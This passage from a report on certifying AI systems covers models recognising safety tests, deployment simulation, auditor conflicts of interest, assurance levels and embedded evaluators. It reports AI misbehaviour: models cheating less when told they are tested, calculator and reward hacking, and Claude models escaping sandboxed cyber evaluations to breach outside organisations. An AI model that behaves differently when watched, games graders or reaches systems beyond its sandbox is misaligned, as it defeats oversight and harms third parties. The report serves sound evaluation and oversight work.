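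Williams and colleagues found a much starker contrast when they showed GPT-5.2 its own records. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or doing homework.

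Both studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. To study whether models notice tests unprompted, researchers have mostly read the reasoning that models write before they answer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an experimental stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, which rewarded it for solving difficult problems and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests. It never wrote this in tests of ability.

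Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the same training run in a later post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They found that the model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded or supervised, even on some tasks where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed. Such reasoning was rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of its employees' coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

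However, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant evaluation awareness that was "not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore also looked at the model's internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each record of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that evaluation awareness appeared to shape one of the model's substantive choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the records for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

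Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect when they are being tested for safety. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What recognition does to behaviour

A model that can distinguish tests from real use could fail far more often in use than in testing. Suppose it fails in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, it fails 0.1 per cent of all tests, which would just meet a limit of one failure in 1,000. If it also misclassifies 5 per cent of real cases as tests, it fails in 9.5 per cent of real cases. This is a version of Srivastava's rare trigger.

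In at least one experiment, Fable 5.2 apparently cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a certifier who announces a test may see much better behaviour than a customer would.

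OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models heeded warnings they came across during a task, both in a safety test and in comparable real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae, all six models heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones, the models wrote that they were being tested.

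The explanation seems to be that the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Announcing a test had no significant effect, but stating the right objective substantially raised the success rate, and stating the wrong one substantially lowered it. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the test cases and real cases in that comparison matched only approximately.

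*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also distinguishes detecting a test from behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

A certifier therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a standard amount for evaluation awareness, because the effect differs in size and even direction between models and tests. Developers also don't always report the effect. cheema complains that Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether the 43 per cent made the audit too favourable or too harsh. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator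 that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The scores may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A certificate usually needs more than a comparison, because a threshold such as one failure in 1,000 applies to the failure rate itself.

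### Tests built from real conversations

Taking tests from real use can make them harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates of each type with those from the simulation.

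The new tests were almost indistinguishable from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones. The imaginary model that failed 0.1 per cent of standard tests and 9.5 per cent of real cases would fail about 9.5 per cent of tests like these, so a certifier would detect the problem.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how it behaved after release. Across the releases they studied, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts did so in seven. An audit of simulated conversations would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

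The simulation was less good at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but a certifier doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which the simulation put at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product. The researchers estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5 times, so better engineering could make the forecasts considerably more accurate.

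Agents are more difficult to simulate because their actions have consequences. If an agent deletes a file, the file must be missing when the next command runs, and testers should not let an untested model delete real files. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to networks, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice the difference.

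The method requires conversations with an earlier product, so it can't support the first release of a new kind of system. Outsiders usually don't have these records. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error across three models rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A simulation of a million conversations will also probably miss a disaster that occurs once in 10 million. Because the sample comes from past use, it leaves out whatever people will first try when a model gains a new ability.

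### Gradual release, monitoring and expiry

Releasing a system to a few people first, like the gradual approvals that Bakirtzis and colleagues propose, limits the harm from a bad forecast and lets developers observe the system in real use. OpenAI did this inside the company with a model built for long tasks, then tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence that early use helped the company fix known problems, but not that the safeguards would catch new ones. Early users may also differ from later ones. For instance, a company won't learn how a model treats frightened patients by watching its own programmers use it.

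Monitoring after release can detect changes in the product, its users or its inputs, but it needs enough data and a reliable way to judge them. A person reading 1,000 random turns would have only about a 30 per cent chance of seeing any calculator hacking by GPT-5.4. Automatic graders can read far more, but Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception often depends on written reasoning that shows the model's intentions, which future models may not produce.

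Only some jurisdictions require monitoring by law. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* notes that the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, while the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting failures. The Act also requires monitoring of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

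The certificate can also expire whenever the product changes significantly. None of these studies tested such a rule, so the case for it rests on evidence that old results become unreliable. GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking both arrived with updates. Tests also become outdated. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Repeating last year's tests on this year's model could therefore produce a better score that predicts behaviour in use less accurately. The rule would also need to define a significant change. If only a new model triggered expiry, the rule would have missed the changes that Williams and colleagues observed between releases.

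### Examining the model's internals

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six models studied. At each model's best layer, the probes scored above 0.7 on the same scale as *EvalDetectBench*, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe scoring near 0.7 would still misclassify many prompts, and even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information.

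*A Calibrated Instrument* describes a causal experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved the same way during a test as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also reports that researchers can manipulate the signals of evaluation awareness in open models this way.

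A certifier could use this to measure the effect that cheema wanted Anthropic to report, by running the same cases twice, once normally and once with the signal for "this is a test" suppressed. If the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the certifier should not rely on the first figure. But suppressing the signal might also cause failures by damaging some unrelated ability, so the certifier would need a third run with an equally large but irrelevant change. Hua and colleagues also knew what their model's hidden behaviour was, because they had trained it in. Nobody has that knowledge of a commercial model, and an outsider can't attempt the experiment unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyse the internals of its models.

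## Can external evaluators be relied on?

An outside evaluator's favourable report is good evidence about a system only if the evaluator was willing to report bad news, could see the evidence for it and was competent enough to recognise it. AI developers have a lot of influence over the first two conditions, because they usually choose their evaluators and decide what to show them.

### When a company pays its own auditor

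A company that chooses and pays its auditor can reward leniency without offering a bribe. Suppose two laboratories test equally well, but only one gives borderline systems the benefit of the doubt. Developers of borderline systems will hire that one, and the stricter laboratory will lose business until it relaxes its standards. Agreeing on a fee in advance doesn't solve this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that an auditor may still think future work depends on favourable findings.

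The best evidence about this conflict comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. On paper, the auditors faced strict rules. They had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

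The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each factory an auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

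Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very low ones would have looked less believable. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Factories under the new system reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

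Repeating a fifth of the readings is a serious risk for an auditor who cheats often. If each factory has an independent one in five chance of a repeat visit and an auditor falsifies ten reports, the chance that none of those ten factories is revisited is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, for example, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a side payment from the factory. Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat, because the regulator often punished factories it knew had broken the rules, and punished the worst most severely.

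An evaluation of an AI system is harder to recheck than the concentration of sulphur dioxide in a chimney, which has a true value that a second visit can measure. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's answer was deceptive. But a second evaluator can rerun a random sample of tests and read the same transcripts, which would at least reveal invented or selectively reported results.

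### A certificate for the wrong implants

Product certification can fail even without proof that the certifier was lenient. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, had certified PIP's quality system, and PIP paid for the work. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone and the related records. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

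In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European law had not generally required certifiers to make unannounced visits, test implants or examine the manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Any of these checks might have exposed PIP. Its purchase records, for instance, could have shown that it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

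*AI Certification*, a review of certification programmes, finds that they commonly fail in one of two ways. Either the holder doesn't do what the certificate says it does, or doing it doesn't achieve the programme's goal. PIP is an example of the first, and the AI management certificate held by the maker of a faulty brake would be an example of the second.

### The incentives of AI evaluators

Many evaluators of frontier AI are nonprofits, and Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers generally fund their work. Philanthropic funding removes only part of the conflict of interest, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model and can lose that access over a harsh report.

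Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is also hard to remove because there are few leading developers. Under rules in other industries, a client often counts as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees. An evaluator paid equally by five developers would receive 20 per cent from each, and would need at least seven equally paying clients to stay below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could also take on other kinds of work.

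### What the auditor sees and has to believe

Evaluators who are willing to report problems still need enough access to find them. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it does embedded evaluation, but testing a finished model clearly can't prevent an accident that happened during its training.

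Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At each level the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Outputs of several versions of one system, including its written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and the documents have no glaring gaps |
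| 2: moderate | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined |
| 3: high | The internals and training data of all models; continuous records of training, use and computing power; any process and all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Major hidden training runs and serious misstatements are very unlikely |
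| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, and staff and buildings at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat |

Suppose a developer claims that it never runs its most capable model without a monitor. At level 1, the auditor asks whether this is true and mostly has to accept the answer. At level 2, the auditor can read a sample of logs and ask engineers what they do when the monitor breaks. This could expose carelessness, but if the developer secretly runs the model on separate computers, those runs may not appear in any log the auditor sees.

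At level 3, the auditor can compare the logs with the company's total use of computing power. If the company's computers did 100 units of work and the logs cover only 90, the company has to explain the other ten. A company could still pass this check by falsifying the measurements of computing power. At level 4, several independent teams look for that kind of fraud, for example by taking sample chips apart to check for tampering.

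As of January 2026, the highest level evaluators had achieved was level 1. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily, but were uncertain about both. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would carry out or insure such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company.

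They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading developer. The more serious limitation of level 2 is that the auditor still assumes the company is not lying, so the audit can't reassure anyone who mainly worries that the company might be lying.

### Whether evaluators do the work well

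Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Excluding them all would make the evaluators more independent but less expert, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

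A standard procedure could make results depend less on who does the assessment. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what during a system's life, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric that rates the system and its development against best practice, and a template for the final report. They tried it on a program that tags documents for a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it.

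Kim and colleagues found early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system. But they define effectiveness as a causal link between using the framework and a result, such as finding a fault. Two trials without a comparison can't establish that link, because an experienced assessor might have found the same faults without the framework. The researchers also ran both trials themselves, so it is unclear how well outsiders could use the framework. They call for larger and longer studies.

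Their definition of "third party" is also loose. It includes anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department would qualify. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance.

Evaluators also have to run dangerous tests safely. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers often give it an imitation network to attack, and they have to make sure it can't reach a real one. In 2026 this precaution failed several times. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments, then entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured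 evaluations, dating back to April. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a cybersecurity evaluation.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. METR, which had examined the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, began investigating Anthropic's incidents too. Its proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

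These failures matter for certification because a laboratory could be excellent at judging models but careless about containing them. Some of the containment is easy to check. Before each test, someone who didn't build the environment could try to reach an outside address from inside it. This wouldn't find every route a capable model might discover, but it would catch an internet connection left open by mistake.

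### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, in a voluntary accord at the White House, leading developers committed to external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but people who sell a company's products together with it are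 still poorly placed to criticise those products.

The arrangement with METR is more independent. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

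Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the second tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Readers should be cautious about favourable reports from this tier, because they can't know whether Anthropic has blocked any unfavourable ones.

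Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This concern is reasonable, but details of how a company trains a model may be both trade secrets and the best evidence about the model's risks.

OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors, announced on 16 November, vary in scope. Six people from Apollo Research would work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, they will spend more than six times as many working days as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the nonprofit's staff review how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR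 would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and planned a second assessment, of the company's monitors.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, has a different role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a certifier should treat it as help with development.

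Critics objected that OpenAI's terms fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

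Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an engineer's warning may never reach the public if the only evidence is in a system that Apollo can't examine. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It can do the same for redactions, which OpenAI can't request just because a finding is unfavourable. These disclosures at least show certifiers where the gaps in a report are.

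These rules are useful only if employees are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this fear.

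The teams' small size is another limitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right about an audit of the whole company, but six people can thoroughly investigate one training run or one monitoring system. The value of their report depends on whether its conclusions stay within that scope.

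By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, METR's work at Anthropic goes well beyond level 1 but falls short of level 3, which would include full access to the models' internals. Apollo's pilot is as long as a level 2 audit and provides many of the same records, but it restricts the interviews that should help the auditor learn what the records omit.

### Who could pay, punish and check the evaluators

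Governments could evaluate AI systems themselves. Brundage and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it is larger than the private nonprofits and doesn't need developers' fees. But a British institute can't force a company in California to give it access, and governments have interests of their own. CNBC describes President Trump as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Governments also publish little about their assessments, although the British institute publishes more than most. A public evaluator is most useful where the evidence is secret for good reason, such as results from tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

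Pooled funding is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them. If six developers each needed two level 2 audits a year, at $1 million per audit, the fund would need $12 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so a levy of this size would be affordable.

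Copying the random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements, while SecureBio and Apollo Research have different skills and aren't interchangeable. The body could instead assign evaluators by expertise and have a second evaluator recheck a random part of the work. The body would also have to be independent of the industry, or the companies would be choosing their auditors collectively. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay evaluators, because there is little evidence about the alternatives, but they want progress towards one by the end of 2026.

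They also suggest that insurers could pay for audits. An insurer loses money if an auditor overlooks a serious risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. But this incentive only applies to losses up to the policy's limit. An insurer that will pay at most $100 million has little reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $10 billion, and the worst AI accidents could cause losses far larger than any ordinary policy covers.

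Legal liability could also make evaluators more careful, since a lenient certificate would expose them to lawsuits from people harmed by the product. Such lawsuits can take years. After women with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, French courts changed direction more than once over the following decade. A nonprofit with 20 employees also could not compensate the victims of a major accident, and the threat of a ruinous lawsuit might persuade it to stop doing evaluations or to fill its reports with disclaimers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice. Evaluators who invent results or conceal conflicts of interest should not have this protection.

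Developers can be sued too. ITPro reports that California took OpenAI to court in November, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". The risk of such lawsuits gives a company a reason to want honest advice in private, but it may also make the company more reluctant to let an evaluator publish that advice.

Accreditation can exclude evaluators who lack basic skills or have obvious conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. This body would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The inspections are essential because certification rules alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. More than a quarter of their reports falsely showed a reading within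 the limit, even though the auditors had to be certified and could lose their certification for cheating.

A public record of evaluators' past work would also help. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, mentions that patients can look up outcomes in some areas of healthcare. Buyers of AI systems could similarly look up which systems an evaluator had approved and what later went wrong with them. For rare disasters, though, a clean record would be weak evidence of an evaluator's skill.

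The oversight body could measure skill more directly by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the body could train several models with hidden faults, mix them with ordinary ones and ask evaluators to find the faulty ones. It would also have to count false alarms, or an evaluator could pass by calling every model faulty. If an evaluator found all ten planted faults, the body could say with 95 per cent confidence that the evaluator would detect at least 74 per cent of faults of that kind, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

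## When certification should stand in for design-time evidence

Even an honest and skilled evaluator can only certify what the evidence supports, so regulators and buyers still have to decide when tests of the finished product are enough. Published criteria help with parts of this decision, mainly how thorough an assessment should be and who should do it.

### Criticality, depth and the choice of evaluator

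*Certification of AI systems*, a 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel published by Germany's Plattform Lernende Systeme, ties the need for certification to how critical a system is in its context of use. Criticality depends on the risk to human life and other legally protected interests, and on how far people can intervene in what the system does. A program that adjusts a ventilator by itself at night is therefore more critical than one that suggests the same settings to a nurse. More critical systems should undergo more detailed tests. The certifier should assess a system before launch, and reassess it regularly if the system continues to learn.

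These criteria show when a system needs certification, but not when certification is enough. As criticality rises, the tolerable failure rate falls, and it soon becomes too low to demonstrate by testing the finished product. Test results alone are therefore often least adequate for the systems that most need certification. Heesen and colleagues go beyond test results by recommending certification of the product, or of the product and its development process together, ideally starting while the makers are still writing the specification. Their scheme is weaker when certification is voluntary, because companies can then judge criticality for themselves and have a reason to judge it low.

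A certifier can put numbers on the room for human intervention. Suppose people use a system N times a year and society will accept at most k serious accidents a year. If a person catches a share c of the system's dangerous errors in time, the system can fail in at most this share of uses:

p = k / (N(1 − c))

If a system will be used a million times, ten accidents are acceptable and nobody checks for errors, it can fail at most once in 100,000 uses. If a person catches 95 per cent of the errors, the limit rises to one in 5,000, which is much easier to test. But people who have used a reliable system for months may stop checking it carefully. If they catch only half of the errors, the limit becomes one in 50,000, so the certifier has to measure c, the share of errors caught, among experienced users rather than assume it.

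Brundage and colleagues would accept a lower assurance level where a mistake in the audit would do little damage, and want a higher one where the company has a strong incentive to cut corners. Suppose a deeper audit costs $500,000 more and would catch half of the serious faults that a basic one misses. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the basic audit has missed a fault that would do $100 million of damage, the deeper audit prevents $1 million of expected damage and is worth the extra cost. The company may still refuse to pay for it if other people would bear the damage. Brundage and colleagues recommend minimum levels for frontier AI but deliberately leave the other thresholds open.

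In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine auditing regimes, most from other industries, to decide who should evaluate advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations that need access to a model's internals, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private evaluators under public oversight could run black-box tests and audit governance and security. This division makes sense for frontier models, but a laboratory that tests vehicle detectors doesn't handle such sensitive information, so there is little reason for the state to do that work.

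### Five questions

The following questions combine these criteria with the evidence about testing, behaviour in use and evaluators. They are a synthesis, not an established standard.

1. Can the certifier define the scenario and sample it? This requires random cases from real use, and little risk that attackers will search for the system's weak points.
2. Can testing reach the required failure rate? In practice, the limit can be no stricter than about one failure in 1,000 uses, or perhaps one in 10,000 under tightly controlled conditions.
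3. Will the system stay the same, or will the certifier test it again when it changes? New tools, instructions and users also count as changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.
4. Is the harm limited and reversible? Tests sometimes pass a bad system. A regulator can accept this if monitoring would reveal the mistake early and someone could put most of the damage right.
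5. Is the evaluator independent, with enough access? For a narrow product, the evaluator may need only the exact version on sale and new test cases. To check a claim about how a developer trains or supervises a model, the evaluator also needs records, logs and private interviews with staff.

If all five answers are yes, a certificate can substitute for an explanation of how the system works. If testing can't reach the required failure rate, or the developer updates the system faster than anyone can retest it, a certificate can only supplement design evidence, such as a proof about a guard or a safety case. If nobody can define the scenario and the harm could be severe and permanent, the regulator should restrict the use until the answers improve, or withhold approval. If the only problem is the evaluator, the remedy is to find a better evaluator.

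A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Testing on a million images provides little evidence about the program hospitals will buy if the evaluator received a different version. But the acceptable number of accidents should depend on what happens without the system. If radiologists working alone miss one tumour in 100, a limit of one in 1,000 would keep out a program that misses one in 200, and patients would be worse off.

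| System | Can the scenario be sampled? | Can tests reach the failure rate? | Is it stable or retested? | Is harm limited? | Suitable evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that counts construction vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes, cheaply | Yes | Private laboratory | Certification can substitute |
| Robotaxi | Mostly | Not before launch | Frequent updates | No | Public authority | Certification can only supplement |
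| Chest X-ray program, for common conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the version is fixed | Mostly, with monitoring | Accredited private body | Certification can substitute |
| General-purpose agent with tools | No | No | Frequent changes | Not without strict permissions | Public body and private specialists | Restrict or withhold |

### A detector on a construction site

Suppose a rental company uses a detector to count its vehicles on building sites and bill the builders. A certifier can record random minutes from the site cameras and have people label the vehicles. If the detector must find at least 90 per cent of each type, the certifier can collect 100 random examples per type and pass the detector if it misses at most four of each. Seven types of vehicle would require 700 examples, which a laboratory could label again whenever the maker retrains the network. The detector that Billeter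 and colleagues trained would almost certainly fail, since it missed about two in five dump trucks.

Certification can substitute for design evidence here because a missed truck leads to a wrong bill, which the company can correct from the video. The laboratory doesn't need to see the network's weights, and a proof about them would add little that the customer cares about.

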